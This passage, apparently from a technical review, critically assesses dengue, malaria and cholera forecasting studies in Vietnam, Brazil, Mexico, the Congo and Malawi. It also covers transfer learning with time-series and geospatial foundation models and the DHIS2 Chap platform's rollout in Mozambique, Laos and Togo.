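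The seasonal average's scores raise a doubt about this result. The average of past Julys is the same whether calculated in January or June, so its error should hardly depend on lead time. Yet the error rises 48%, from 23.93 to 35.38. The six-month forecasts may cover slightly fewer months, but losing six of the 39 could raise an average error by 18% at most. The baseline's error in predicting the peak month also grows steadily, from 2.38 months to 5.76. One possible explanation is that the researchers matched the seasonal averages to the month when D-MOSS issued its forecast instead of the month it was forecasting.

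If the seasonal average's one-month figure of 23.93 is the right one for every lead time, D-MOSS beat the seasonal average only one month ahead. That is uncertain without the underlying calculations, but the long-range advantage needs checking before anyone relies on it. The D-MOSS errors are not in doubt, and they are about the same at six months as at two, which is a good result in its own right.

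The one-month result needs to be checked against persistence, the obvious baseline at that lead time, but Campbell and colleagues compared D-MOSS only with the seasonal average and with random draws from each province's own counts. The random draws, with an RMSE of 40.95, were much easier to beat than the seasonal average.

### The outbreak of June 2022

Dengue in Vietnam usually peaks in September or October. In June 2022 the country recorded 63,220 cases, the most in any month of the evaluation, and 31 provinces reached their peak for the year. D-MOSS correctly forecast a June peak in one of them, Tay Ninh, and only one month ahead.

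The seasonal average could not have predicted an early epidemic either. But D-MOSS had larger errors than the seasonal average in forecasts for June made three to six months ahead.

Campbell and colleagues suggest that covid-19 restrictions had suppressed dengue for two years, leaving more people without immunity when they were lifted. In Quang Nam province, one serotype also rose from 6% of positive samples in 2020–2021 to 51% in 2022. D-MOSS had no data on immunity or serotypes, and its climate inputs could not have revealed either change. This explanation is plausible, but we can't tell from one outbreak how much better the forecasts would have been with such data.

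### Accuracy against always answering "no"

Campbell and colleagues also tested whether the outbreak probabilities would have helped with four decisions they had worked out with Vietnamese health officials. The budgeting decision depended on which provinces would have more outbreak months than usual. Two others depended on which months would exceed the threshold, one in provinces with a wet spring and the other, for early warning, in provinces where cases were already rising. The last, on managing an outbreak, depended on which month would be the peak.

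The evaluation used forecasts issued in April 2020 for June to October and set the outbreak threshold at the mean plus two standard deviations. Outbreaks were rare by this definition, so always predicting no outbreak is a strong baseline.

| Decision | Events | Accuracy of always "no" | Brier score of always "no" | D-MOSS Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budgeting | 8 of 63 provinces | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.161 |
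| Weather | 18 of 285 province-months | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.161–0.2 |
| Early warning | 9 of 50 province-months | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.161–0.2 |
| Peak month | 8 of 40 province-months | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.383 |

At the best cut-off for each decision, D-MOSS's accuracy ranged from 0.825 to 0.94, almost exactly what the baseline of always answering "no" achieves. The 0.825 must be 33 correct answers out of 40 for the peak month, one more than the baseline's 32. For the weather question, D-MOSS got at most two more of the 285 answers right than the baseline. A model with no skill would do about as well, because a high enough cut-off stops every alarm. Campbell and colleagues point out that the rarity of outbreaks probably explains these high accuracies, so they report other measures too.

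At a cut-off of 0.5, the positive predictive value (PPV) was between 0.166 and 0.412, so most alarms were false. Only one set of counts fits the published figures for budgeting.

| | More outbreak months than usual | Not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-MOSS warned | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| D-MOSS did not warn | 3 | 40 | 43 |
| Total | 8 | 55 | 63 |

D-MOSS was right about 45 of 63 provinces (71%), but always predicting no outbreak would have been right about 55. It caught 5 of the 8 provinces that had outbreaks, a sensitivity of 0.625. The 95% interval is about 0.31 to 0.86, so the true sensitivity could be worse than a coin toss or very good.

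D-MOSS's warnings can be useful even if they are less accurate than always predicting "no outbreak", because that baseline never prompts preventive action. Suppose a preventive campaign costs $100,000 per province and saves $1 million if an outbreak was coming. Acting on the 20 warnings would cost $2 million and save $5 million, for a net gain of $3 million. Running campaigns in all 63 provinces would gain $1.7 million, and doing nothing would gain nothing. With these counts, following D-MOSS is the best option when a campaign saves between 4 and about 14 times its cost in a province with an outbreak. Below that range, doing nothing is better, and above it, running campaigns everywhere is better.

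The poor result for the peak month is weak evidence of how well D-MOSS forecasts, because the test counted something different from what D-MOSS predicts. The researchers selected eight provinces that exceeded the threshold for at least three months in a row, then counted only the worst month in each as an event. D-MOSS gives the probability of exceeding the threshold, so a perfect forecast would have flagged at least 24 months, of which at most eight would count as correct. That forecast would have had a PPV of at most 33%, an accuracy of at most 60% and a Brier score of at least 0.4. D-MOSS's Brier score was 0.383, slightly better than a perfect forecast could have achieved, since lower scores are better.

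For the other decisions, D-MOSS ranked places by risk better than it estimated the probabilities. Its AUC was above 0.8 for the weather and early-warning questions, and highest for early warning at 0.851. Campbell and colleagues consider an AUC above 0.8 good enough for direct use in decisions. But its Brier scores for budgeting and the weather were worse than those of a forecaster who always gave a probability of zero, and for early warning the two scores were too close to tell which was better. When a model ranks risk well but has poor Brier scores, its probabilities are usually too high, which recalibration can often correct.

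The choice of 2020 as the test year may partly explain the high probabilities. By one estimate, covid-19 restrictions reduced Vietnam's dengue cases by 34% between April and December 2020. If so, a model driven by climate and past cases would issue more false alarms than in an ordinary year. Campbell and colleagues chose 2020 because it was one of only two complete calendar years in the evaluation and its case total was close to the recent average. Results from a single year can't show whether the high probabilities were temporary.

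Waiting a month for the May forecast helped only slightly. The AUC rose by 0.016 to 0.055, but the Brier scores got worse.

Changing the outbreak threshold made far more difference. With the 75th percentile, the PPV rose to 0.86 for budgeting and 0.63 for the weather, again at a cut-off of 0.5. D-MOSS hadn't changed, but more provinces now counted as having an outbreak. Its sensitivity was lower, meaning it missed a larger share of them.

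### A district forecast for the Mekong Delta

Vietnam's mosquito control teams work by district, so provincial forecasts are too coarse for them. In *A district-level ensemble model to enhance dengue prediction and control*, Areed, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) forecast dengue one to three months ahead for 112 districts of the Mekong Delta. They tested 72 models and combined the forecasts of five into an ensemble.

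The researchers first scored the models on 2012–2016, training on data up to each month and forecasting the next three. Three months ahead, the ensemble's continuous ranked probability score (CRPS, where lower is better) was 3.20 and the seasonal reference model's was 12.2, giving the ensemble a skill of 74%. But they had used those same years to choose the five models and set their weights, which favors the ensemble. *Multi-model approach to understand and predict past and future dengue epidemic dynamics* also notes that some dengue ensembles have not kept the development and test periods separate.

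The reference model was also easy to beat. It used the season and the district but not recent case counts. It also assumed that counts vary only as much as chance would produce if infections were independent, which makes its prediction ranges far too narrow for an epidemic disease. One of the five chosen models added cases from three months earlier and a smooth trend over time, with no weather data, and its CRPS of 4.41 accounted for about 87% of the total gain. Areed and colleagues compare their CRPS of 3.20 favorably with scores above 4 in studies of provinces, but the comparison is weak because CRPS is in the same units as the counts and districts have fewer cases than provinces.

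Areed and colleagues then tested the ensemble on data from 2017–2022, which they had not used to build it. This is a better test, and the results were weaker. With the 95th percentile as the threshold, the ensemble classified 69% of district-months correctly three months ahead, compared with 58% for the reference model.

| Year | Ensemble accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 77% |
| 2018 | 73% |
| 2019 | 65% |
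| 2020 | 72% |
| 2021 | 71% |
| 2022 | 56% |

The ensemble did worst in 2019 and 2022, when dengue departed from its usual pattern. In 2022, its forecasts either missed the sharp rises in cases or increased only once cases had risen.

Even an accuracy of 69% may be worse than always predicting no outbreak. Areed and colleagues set the threshold from the same calendar month "across all available years". If that means the whole record from 2004 to 2022, each district exceeds its threshold for a given month, such as July, in only one year. Even if all of those outbreaks fell in the six test years, always predicting no outbreak would be right at least 83% of the time. If they used only the years before each forecast, outbreaks could be more common and this baseline less accurate. Publishing the number of outbreaks in the test years would allow a direct comparison.

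The ensemble's probabilities were also too extreme in 2012–2016. Outbreaks happened more often than forecast when the predicted risk was low and less often when it was high. Areed and colleagues plan a trial that will randomly assign districts either to act on warnings, for example when the forecast risk passes 80%, or to respond only after cases appear. If these errors persist, the actual risk will be below 80% when the forecast is 80%, and the program will act more often than it intends.

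### Brazil's record season

In *A statistical model for forecasting probabilistic epidemic bands for dengue cases*, Freitas, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) made a simple forecasting model for Brazil that uses only past case counts. It forecasts a full year of weekly dengue cases in 118 health districts, starting each October.

| Season | Median forecast | 90th percentile | Actual cases |
|---|---|---|---|
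| 2022–2023 | 980,013 | 2,371,785 | 1,436,034 |
| 2023–2024 | 1,070,672 | 2,221,557 | 6,454,020 |

The count for 2023–2024 was six times the median forecast and almost three times the 90th percentile. In a typical season, about 12 of the 118 districts should exceed their forecast's 90th percentile, but 30 did in 2022–2023 and 70 did the next year. Districts in one country tend to have epidemics together, so these misses are not independent. Still, the model gave far too little probability to seasons unlike those in the past.

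Freitas and colleagues explain that their model can't predict an epidemic unlike any before it. The 2023–2024 epidemic was more than three times as large as the previous record. Dengue had spread to new areas, and the El Niño climate pattern may have helped mosquitoes. Freitas and colleagues intend the forecast mainly as a baseline, so that a health officer can see early when a season is moving outside the range of past seasons. It served that purpose in 2023–2024, when weekly cases were above the forecast's 90th percentile for most of the season. It was much less useful the previous October for deciding how many hospital beds to prepare.

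The next season's forecast had a median of 1,526,523 and a 90th percentile of 3,803,898, largely because the model's training data now included the record epidemic. A single extreme year can make a baseline based on past seasons much more cautious.

### The Infodengue-Mosqlimate challenge

Brazil's forecasters also run an open competition that lets researchers compare models on the same data and targets. The Mosqlimate platform stores the entries. Ganem, Vacaro and colleagues (2024) explain in *Mosqlimate* that comparisons are otherwise difficult because studies use different datasets, many of them closed.

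In the 2024 edition, six teams forecast dengue in five states. Fiocruz, the public health foundation that helps run the competition, says there were ten test targets, one for each state in each of two years. *Leveraging probabilistic forecasts for dengue preparedness and control* reports that no model was consistently best, especially in the abnormal 2024 season. Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *New models improve dengue forecasting in Brazil amid unprecedented outbreaks* describes the center's own climate-based model as among the best during that season's epidemic. According to Codeço (2024), in *Forecasting Arbovirus Diseases*, the organizers didn't know what kind of year would come next, so they prepared ensembles for 2025 under two scenarios, one like 2023 and one like 2024.

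The 2025 edition was larger. Coelho (2025), in *Infodengue-Mosqlimate Challenge 2025*, reports that 15 teams submitted 19 models. The organizers kept 15, excluding three for methodological problems and one that came without forecasts. Each team used data up to June to forecast weekly cases in every state for the season from October to the following October, so the last week was about 15 months ahead. The organizers tested the models on three past seasons. They added up each model's weekly WIS and divided by the number of cases to make large and small states comparable.

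They then selected the five best models from the first two seasons, combined them into an ensemble and tested it on the third. This separates model selection from testing better than the Mekong study's first comparison did. The ensemble was on average 12% more accurate than the best single model, and more consistent across states. Wu, Meyer and colleagues (2025), in *Ensemble approaches for short-term dengue fever forecasts*, found a similar pattern in forecasts one to three months ahead for more than 180 locations, with ensembles dependable but not always the best choice.

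The 12% is the gain over the best rival model, not over a seasonal average, so a ministry can't tell from it how much the forecasting improved on a simple baseline. The test seasons had also already happened. The rules kept later data out of the training sets, but every team designing a model in 2025 knew that 2024 had been a record year.

In a presentation to the health ministry in October 2025, Coelho presented a forecast of 1.8 million probable cases for the season from October 2025 to September 2026. The ministry used the figure in an alert to local managers, *Nota Informativa Nº 12/2025-CGARB/DEDT/SVSA/MS* (Ministério da Saúde, 2025), to warn of a season with epidemic features, though smaller than 2024.

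Dengue cases instead fell sharply. Ministério da Saúde's *Panorama epidemiológico e ações de vigilância e controle vetorial de arboviroses* (2026) counted 164,956 probable cases by 23 March, 77% fewer than a year earlier. Ministério da Saúde's *Nota Informativa 10* (2026) put the count for 2026 at 392,816 by mid-June. That count leaves out about 29 weeks of the season. If those weeks averaged about 7,700 cases, as in the second half of 2025, the season's total would be around 600,000, a third of the forecast.

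The definition of a case may explain part of the gap. In its 2026 note, the ministry describes the next forecast as a count of suspected cases, and Brazil eventually discards about 40% of those. If the 1.8 million were also suspected cases, the forecast would amount to about 1.1 million probable cases, still far too high.

A simple baseline that repeated the 1.63 million cases recorded in the first 47 weeks of 2025 would have missed by almost as much. The decline also extended beyond Brazil. PAHO's *Dengue Epidemiological Situation in the Region of the Americas* (2026) reports 53% fewer suspected cases across the region than in the same period of 2025.

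The forecast for 2026–2027 is about 1.7 million suspected cases, with a range of 1.04 million to 5.60 million. The range includes both an ordinary season and one close to the 2024 record, which reflects the uncertainty but makes planning hard. To test the forecast, the organizers would have to publish a seasonal average with its own range now and score both when the season ends in October 2027.

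## Borrowing data from other places

Brazil's dengue records go back more than two decades, so its forecasters can build a seasonal average and test it on many past epidemics. A health service that started weekly reporting two years ago has only two observations for each week of the year, too few to show what a normal July looks like. A flexible model trained on so few weeks would probably overfit.

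The main technical answer to scarce health data is transfer learning, in which researchers train a model where data are plentiful, then adjust it with the few local records available. They can borrow case counts from another country, unrelated series such as road traffic, simulated epidemics, or satellite and phone data about the place itself.

### General time-series models

A time-series foundation model is a large model trained once on a huge, mixed collection of time series. It forecasts a district's future case counts from recent ones without training on local data. Google's TimesFM and Amazon's Chronos-2 are two examples.

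In *EpiCastBench*, Panja, Li and colleagues (2026) compared Chronos-2 and TimesFM with 13 other methods on 40 public sets of case counts. In the shortest forecasts (seven days, four weeks or six months ahead, depending on how often cases were counted), Chronos-2 had an average rank of 2.0 and TimesFM 2.4, while the next best method had 5.7. The other methods ran on default settings, so tuning might have narrowed the gap.

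Panja and colleagues conclude that older methods often suit mosquito-borne diseases better than foundation models do. Even so, one of the two foundation models had the smallest scaled error in the shortest forecasts on seven of the nine dengue datasets, all but Brazil and the Philippines. In Brazil, both models did worse than repeating the last month's count. The same happened with a short series of covid-19 counts from Chile, in which 71% of the values were zeros.

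The simplest rule Panja and colleagues tested was repeating the last count, and they didn't include a seasonal average. Their datasets are also unlike the records of a struggling health service. None comes from Africa, none covers malaria or cholera, and only 79 values are missing across all 40. The benchmark is good evidence that these models can forecast from short records, but it hardly tests whether they can forecast from incomplete records.

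TimesFM's training data may also have included some of the test data, because its developers trained it partly on real series and these counts had been public for years. This is less of a concern for Chronos-2, which was trained mainly on synthetic series and did about as well, so leakage probably doesn't explain the whole advantage.

Developers make a similar case using European data. *Chronos-2* (2026) compares the model, without local training, to the combined forecast that European health authorities use for respiratory infections, and concludes that general models can complement specialized ones. Europe has some of the most regular reporting in the world, so this too is an easy setting.

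The source of the borrowed data matters. Jafari, Fox and colleagues forecast influenza in ten US regions (*Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting*, 2026). For some tests they held out whole regions, which they say earlier studies rarely did. Pretraining on borrowed series helped most with forecasts three to four weeks ahead, and most of all when those series behaved like influenza, as hospital admissions for flu do.

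Simulated epidemics are another source of data. *Pre-training Epidemic Time Series Forecasters with Compartmental Prototypes* (2025) describes a model trained on millions of simulated outbreaks, and *Reservoir* (2026) describes the simulated data behind Mantis, a forecasting model that health agencies in several countries now use. A simulation records the true number of infections, which surveillance data never include, but its reporting gaps are only as realistic as the programmers' assumptions.

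### A dengue correction from Colombia and Nicaragua

Shukla, Panja and colleagues (2026) borrowed real dengue records in *TREA-Net*. Their method starts with two forecasts of the next eight weeks, one from any ordinary forecasting model and the other from an epidemic equation that projects cases from recent counts, rainfall and temperature.

A small neural network then takes the two forecasts for each state and week, and the difference between them. It outputs an adjustment and a "gate" between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the adjustment to apply. The inputs don't identify the state, so the network works equally well in a country with 15 states or 33.

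Shukla and colleagues trained this network on about 16 years of records from Colombia and 19 from Nicaragua. In a new country they left it unchanged and estimated only two numbers, γ and β:

final forecast = ordinary forecast + γ × gate × adjustment + β

γ strengthens or weakens the borrowed correction, and β moves every forecast up or down. Leaving aside the rescaling of counts, suppose the ordinary forecast is 40 cases, the adjustment is +10, the gate is 0.5, γ is 0.8 and β is 1. The final forecast is 40 + (10 × 0.5 × 0.8) + 1 = 45 cases.

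The researchers tested the correction on five ordinary models in Malaysia and Mexico. They used the first 78 or 104 weeks of each record for fitting and scored the forecasts on the later weeks. The correction produced a statistically significant improvement in nine of the ten settings. The table shows the average weekly error, in cases, for the best of the five models.

| | Malaysia, 78 weeks | Malaysia, 104 weeks | Mexico, 78 weeks | Mexico, 104 weeks |
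|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model trained only on local data | 28.4 | 29.0 | 68.7 | 61.0 |
| TiRex, a general model with no local training | 23.8 | 26.6 | 54.9 | 60.1 |
| TiRex with the borrowed correction | 22.6 | 25.5 | 52.4 | 51.2 |

With 78 weeks of data, most of the improvement came from switching to TiRex, and the correction reduced the error by about another 5%. The correction made a large difference to TiRex only in Mexico with 104 weeks of data, where it reduced the error by 15%.

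Even there, the Colombian and Nicaraguan records may have added nothing. Shukla and colleagues also trained the correction network on 104 weeks of local data alone. In Malaysia its error was 26.8, 5% higher than with borrowed data and slightly higher than that of TiRex with no correction. In Mexico its error was 51.0, almost the same as the 51.2 with borrowed data. Removing the epidemic equation raised the error to 57.1, so the equation accounts for much of the gain in Mexico.

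Besides adapting the two numbers to the new country, the researchers must fit the epidemic equation's coefficients and thresholds to local records. With 78 weeks of Malaysian data, the equation's forecasts alone were off by 1,335 cases a week. Shukla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't be used where there is no local history, where reports are monthly, or during long reporting gaps.

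The significance tests compared repeated training runs on the same data. They suggest that the gains didn't depend on a lucky random start, but results from two countries can't show how often the method would help in other countries. The 90% forecast ranges contained the true count only 87% of the time in Mexico and 81% in Malaysia, because epidemics were larger in the later weeks than in the weeks used to set the ranges.

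The biggest doubt is whether Shukla and colleagues imitated scarcity realistically. They shortened a long record, but the remaining weeks kept their original quality. In a new reporting system, clinics are still joining and staff are still learning the forms, so counts may rise for two years while dengue stays level. Values of γ and β fitted to those years would partly reflect the growth in reporting.

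### Descriptions of places

A geospatial foundation model turns data about a place into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Similar places get similar lists. Google's AlphaEarth describes each ten-meter square of land with 64 numbers, mostly from satellite data. Google's Population Dynamics Foundation Model (PDFM) uses web searches, the kinds of shops and clinics in an area, how busy they are, weather and air quality. It learns to compress these data into 330 numbers and reconstruct them, so it needs no health records. Researchers add the embeddings to an ordinary prediction model as extra inputs.

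The gains from satellite data are typically modest. Nazir, Cheng and Khalid (2026), in *AlphaEarth Satellite Embeddings for Modelling Climate Sensitive Diseases Towards Global Health Resilience*, predicted malaria cases across Nigeria for 2024 after training on earlier years. Adding AlphaEarth to climate and other background data raised R², the share of variation explained, from 0.201 to 0.245. A baseline using the previous year's cases at the same location would have been harder to beat. For childhood respiratory infections in 11 countries, R² rose from 0.157 to 0.206. But in the countries with fewer than 130 survey sites, one type of model overfitted the 64 numbers that AlphaEarth adds. Nazir and colleagues recommend a more robust model, the random forest, where data are scarce.

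### Dengue in Mexico

In *Planetary Geospatial Foundation Models*, Muslim, Slobodkin and colleagues (2026) tested Google's PDFM model on several health problems. Many of the researchers work for Google. A team from Google, Oxford and two Mexican universities ran the dengue test, which covered about 2,450 municipalities from January 2020 to August 2025.

The baseline was TimesFM, given past cases, weather and population. The team trained a second model on the previous 24 months to predict TimesFM's errors from the PDFM numbers, then added the predicted errors to the forecasts. They scored the forecasts with and without this correction using the weighted interval score (WIS), where lower is better.

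One month ahead, PDFM lowered the average WIS by 0.0051, a statistically significant improvement. At three and six months, the average was slightly worse, though not significantly. Muslim and colleagues don't report the baseline's own score, so a reader can't tell whether 0.0051 is large or trivial. Only 47.6% of municipalities got better forecasts at one month, but the average still improved because the improvements were larger than the declines.

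The researchers emphasize that PDFM helped most where dengue was circulating. Forecasts improved in 65–72% of municipalities in months with cases, and in 39% in months without. But forecasters don't know in advance which months will have cases. A correction that raised every forecast a little would also tend to do well in months with dengue and badly in quiet ones. The researchers acknowledge that PDFM's three-month forecasts were too high in quiet months.

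The PDFM numbers also came from October 2023, so forecasts for 2020 to 2023 used information from the future. Muslim and colleagues got almost the same result with numbers from October 2025, and they infer that the numbers describe lasting features of a place. That is plausible and would make the leak harmless, but the second set postdates the entire test, so it can't rule out that future information helped the forecasts. Scoring only the months after October 2023 would be a cleaner check.

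### Cholera in the Democratic Republic of the Congo

The cholera test avoided that problem. Four Google researchers and two from the World Health Organization's African office led it. They trained the model on records up to October 2023 and tested it on the following 89 weeks in 403 health zones. The model had to predict which quiet zones would soon begin an outbreak, defined as at least 100 suspected cases in three weeks. In an earlier Google test, reported in *Earth AI* (2025), TimesFM alone forecast cholera in 24 Congolese provinces better than SARIMAX and Prophet did.

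The new baseline was more demanding because it was a decision-tree model with 12 inputs, such as recent cases, past peaks and the time of year. The researchers added 200 PDFM numbers to it. They counted how many of the five top-ranked zones each week went on to have an outbreak, because response teams work from short lists.

| Lead time | Correct among the top five, case history only | With PDFM |
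|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 28% | 26% |
| 2 weeks | 30% | 31% |
| 4 weeks | 34% | 39% |
| 8 weeks | 36% | 42% |

The improvements at four and eight weeks are statistically significant. The eight-week improvement amounts to about one more correct zone every three weeks. Picking zones at random would be right about 2% of the time, so case history alone accounts for most of the improvement over chance. On a second measure, which summarizes PPV across all cut-offs, the gain at eight weeks was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, though they describe it as significant.

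Muslim and colleagues did not compare the model with a simple rule, such as listing the five zones with the most cholera in the past year. They call the test prospective because the test weeks came after the training weeks, but they ran it on old records that included later corrections.

PDFM's benefit was clearest in the 15 zones with the richest case histories, which had reported cholera in at least half of the weeks before the test. It brought no significant gain in the 340 zones with occasional cholera.

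Missing reports make the result harder to interpret. The Congolese data don't distinguish a week with no report from a week with no cases, so the researchers counted both as zero cases. If fighting cuts off a zone during an outbreak, the data show no cholera, and a correct warning counts as a false alarm. If reports then resume at 100 cases a week, the data show a sudden outbreak. The model's scores may partly measure how well it predicts when zones report.

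### Health facilities in Malawi

Metz, Haggard and colleagues (2025), in *Application and Validation of Geospatial Foundation Model Data*, tried to estimate missing values for places rather than forecast future ones. The team came from the consultancy Cooper/Smith, Malawi's government and Google, and Google's charitable arm funded the work. They used PDFM, AlphaEarth and mobile phone records to predict 15 indicators, most of them from DHIS2, for the areas served by health facilities. They trained their models on a random 80% of areas and tested them on the rest.

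The baselines estimated each area from its neighbors. Models using embeddings did better for 13 of the 15 indicators. One exception was the share of HIV patients whose treatment was not controlling the virus, which the baselines estimated better. The table gives the average cross-validation R² for the model that combined all three sources.

| Indicator | Areas with usable data, of 552 | R² |
|---|---|---|
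| Population density | 503 | 0.63 |
| Share of HIV tests that were positive | 434 | 0.38 |
| Malaria cases per person | 450 | 0.26 |
| Access to antenatal care, as a rate | 463 | 0.06 |
| Tuberculosis cases per person | 327 | 0.04 |
| Child malnutrition cases | 227 | Near zero |

Metz and colleagues suggest that predictions for tuberculosis and malnutrition were poor because few areas had usable data. That may be part of the reason, but predictions for antenatal care were almost as poor with 463 areas. In the same records, the R² was 0.34 for the number of tuberculosis cases but 0.04 for cases per person. Places with more people have more cases of almost every disease, and embeddings predict population well. The study needed a baseline that used population alone, especially for its count indicators.

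Metz and colleagues left out facilities that lacked data for more than 23 of the 29 months, and those where at least 75% of the values were zeros, assuming that most of these zeros were missing reports. That assumption is risky for a disease as rare as tuberculosis. They acknowledge that the exclusions may have biased the results. A random test set drawn from the remaining areas measures how well the model fills gaps in places that mostly have complete data.

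### What borrowing can replace

The developers' strongest argument is that these methods need little computing and add information at a useful time. Shukla and colleagues' adaptation takes under a minute on an ordinary computer. Muslim and colleagues point out that PDFM helped with both dengue and cholera about one to two months ahead, which is enough warning for response teams to move supplies. They suggest that by then recent counts have lost much of their value, while the next change of season is not yet the main influence. This explanation fits both results, but the researchers proposed it after seeing them, so it still needs a test on another disease.

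Borrowed data can describe the climate, the geography and the usual shape of an epidemic, but they are less useful for predictions about individual patients. When Muslim and colleagues added PDFM to a model of depression after childbirth in the United States, the AUC rose only from 0.622 to 0.624, while adding each mother's income and insurance raised it to 0.636.

Borrowed data also cannot establish how many people are ill in a place that reports badly. Suppose two districts have the same climate, roads and population, and each has 1,000 malaria cases. The first reports 800 and the second 200. A model trained on districts like the first will estimate 800 for the second, which is much closer to the truth than the official count. But if bed nets had cut the second district's true cases to 250, and it reported 80% of them, the records would still show 200 and the model would still estimate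 800, more than three times the true number. As with any change in ascertainment, only evidence from outside the case counts could distinguish these situations.

The places with the fewest case reports may also have the least data to borrow. In 2024 only about 20% of people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo used the internet. Google had too little search data there to train the usual PDFM, so it pooled six months of searches and compressed them with a simpler method. Satellite images don't depend on internet access, but they can't show whether a clinic has run out of tests.

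In Malawi, the researchers had no usable malnutrition data for 325 of the 552 areas, and these are where the method is most needed. To check it there, a team could audit the paper registers in a random sample of these areas, including clinics that are hard to reach, and compare the counts with the model's estimates.

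## From a tested model to a working service

An audit can show whether a model's estimates are right, but a malaria officer can use them only if they arrive on time and in a place the officer already checks. Every week, someone has to collect the latest case counts and weather data, run the model, send a warning and act on it. De Hoop, Shu and colleagues, in *Designing National Government Systems to Integrate Malaria Early Warning Systems With Precision* (2026), judge that most malaria models remain disconnected from the national health systems that would have to do this work.

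### What has to work every week

Laos runs its dengue forecasts on a weekly timetable. Software imports weather data daily, clinics send case counts on Monday, the model runs on Tuesday, and alerts go to provincial health offices that evening. This description comes from DHIS2's *Climate & Health at DAC2026*, an AI-generated conference summary that carries a warning about possible errors. In June 2026 staff still had to start parts of the process by hand.

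Each step depends on the ones before it. If the data feed, the model run, the alert and the response each worked in nine weeks out of ten, and failed independently, all four would work in about two weeks out of three (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66).

Some failures are hard to notice. According to an AI-generated DHIS2 guide, the forecasting software can't read newly imported weather data until someone rebuilds a set of database tables. Newer scheduling software, which South Sudan uses, can rebuild the tables automatically. DHIS2 also discards zeros unless an administrator changes a setting, so a month without rain can appear as missing data.

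The response to a forecast needs as much preparation as the software. WHO's *Strengthening national and subnational capacity for dengue preparedness through EWARS* (2025) describes Laotian officials practicing how to use forecasts to trigger actions agreed in advance, such as mosquito control and preparing laboratories. Without such an agreement, officials have to decide every week whether, for example, a 30% chance of an outbreak justifies sending a spraying team.

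Forecasts are also easier to use if they answer a practical question. *Increasing the resolution of malaria early warning systems* (2025) describes a web application for Ifanadiana, the district in Madagascar where researchers developed ZERO-G. The application forecasts malaria three months ahead for each community, shows how many clinics should expect more cases than the year before, and uses the forecasts to estimate the supplies clinics will need.

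### Early attempts in Mozambique and Laos

At the start of 2024, Mozambique had two separate malaria forecasting projects. Researchers from HISP, the University of Oslo center behind the DHIS2 software, examined both, and DHIS2 (2025) describes their findings.

The health ministry's project used a Lancaster University researcher's model and displayed the results on a DHIS2 dashboard. When the HISP team read the code, it discovered that the climate feed had stopped working, so the model was forecasting only from past malaria cases. Staff also had to extract data from DHIS2 and move them by hand to a separate system. Because of these problems, the ministry had not yet evaluated how well the model worked.

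Its developer had meanwhile written a better version. To use it, the Mozambican team would have had to repeat all the work of adapting the code to local data.

The national public health institute ran the other project. Its staff ran their models by hand when needed, without a connection to DHIS2, and the malaria program did not use the forecasts routinely. The difficulty was partly institutional, since the institute answers particular questions for the ministry, which owns the malaria data and has the power to act on them. HISP could not assess the models because it could not get access to the institute's code.

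In Laos, WHO and a researcher from the University of Gothenburg tested EWARS-csd, a warning system that uses climate data. Its results were potentially useful for dengue but less accurate for diarrheal disease. The ministry never integrated the pilot into its national system because EWARS-csd had no interface for exchanging data automatically with other software. HISP and the Gothenburg team later added one.

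HISP has an interest in this diagnosis because it built a platform to solve the problems it describes. But the stopped data feed is a fact, which the team found by reading the running code. A published description of the model would not have revealed it.

### The Chap platform

HISP's Chap Modeling Platform separates the forecasting model from the software around it. According to DHIS2, Chap takes disease data from a country's DHIS2 system, runs any model written to a standard format, and sends the forecasts back to DHIS2 dashboards. It can also trigger an alert when a forecast passes a threshold the country has set. The models run on the country's own servers, so health data don't have to go abroad.

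Users can back-test several models on the same records in Chap, which scores them with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) and a score for prediction ranges. Chap also includes simple seasonal baselines, so a ministry can check whether a complex model beats a seasonal average before adopting it. Many published studies omit this comparison.

Even with Chap, late reports make a back-test too easy unless the ministry has kept dated copies of its data. By mid-2026 researchers had contributed 34 collections of models, and a ministry that tries many of them on the same few malaria seasons should test the best performer again on later months.

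Missing data can also go unnoticed. Data Lab for Social Good's *Leveraging Chap and the DHIS2 Platform for Stock Forecasting* (2026) describes how researchers at Cardiff University and HISP tried Chap's models on supply records as well as disease counts. The researchers warn that zeros in supply records are as ambiguous as those in case counts, yet their demonstration code replaces every missing month with a zero. A shared platform makes this shortcut easy to copy, but also easier for others to spot.

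### Three countries in 2026

DHIS2's country profiles describe how far Chap had come by July 2026.

| Country | Stage of the forecasts | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Mozambique | Installed on the live system and tested, not in operational use | Response procedures, automatic forecasts, skill in reading probabilities |
| Laos | Pilot, with weekly review of dengue forecasts in the emergency operations center | Full automation |
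| Togo | Testing on a separate copy of the national system | Thresholds for action, an alert dashboard |

In Mozambique, Chap's alerts identified three potential malaria surges in two provinces four weeks ahead. DHIS2's *Mozambique* describes four weeks as enough to change the timing of insecticide spraying, but doesn't report whether the surges happened. The malaria program wants two to three months' notice. Several DHIS2 systems still run side by side in the country. *Piloting the CHAP Platform in Mozambique* (Mondlane, 2025) reports that technical limits had already forced the team to scale back its plan to connect Chap to all of them.

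According to the more optimistic conference summary, automated alerts already reach Mozambique's district offices. Both accounts could be true if alerts go out but nobody has decided how to respond. A health ministry official at the conference confirmed that alerts were arriving, but warned that "institutionalisation is not implementation" and said, "We have extreme dependence on partners for the maintenance of the platform." The official wants the government to include Chap in its own planning cycle.

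The earlier Mozambican dashboard is a precedent for that warning, as it was still not operational when its project funding ended in 2022. Chap's current work also relies on outside grants, and it will have to compete with diagnostic tests and medicines for money in the next Global Fund round.

Togo routinely uses a dashboard to plan seasonal chemoprevention, in which health workers give young children preventive malaria drugs during the months of highest risk. DHIS2's *Togo* describes the dashboard, which combines past malaria cases with rainfall but does not forecast disease. It identified districts that needed a longer campaign, and the ministry used the maps to seek Global Fund money for a fourth round of drugs there. Staff did much of the rainfall analysis for the 2024 campaign by hand, according to DHIS2.

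None of the three profiles gives an accuracy figure for the forecasts. For Laos, *Operational climate-sensitive disease forecasting* (Jayatilleke, 2026) reports that a dengue model built on data up to 2022 closely matched the 2023 trend, again without a figure. Dengue rose sharply in 2023, which made it a demanding test, but "closely" could describe a wide range of errors.

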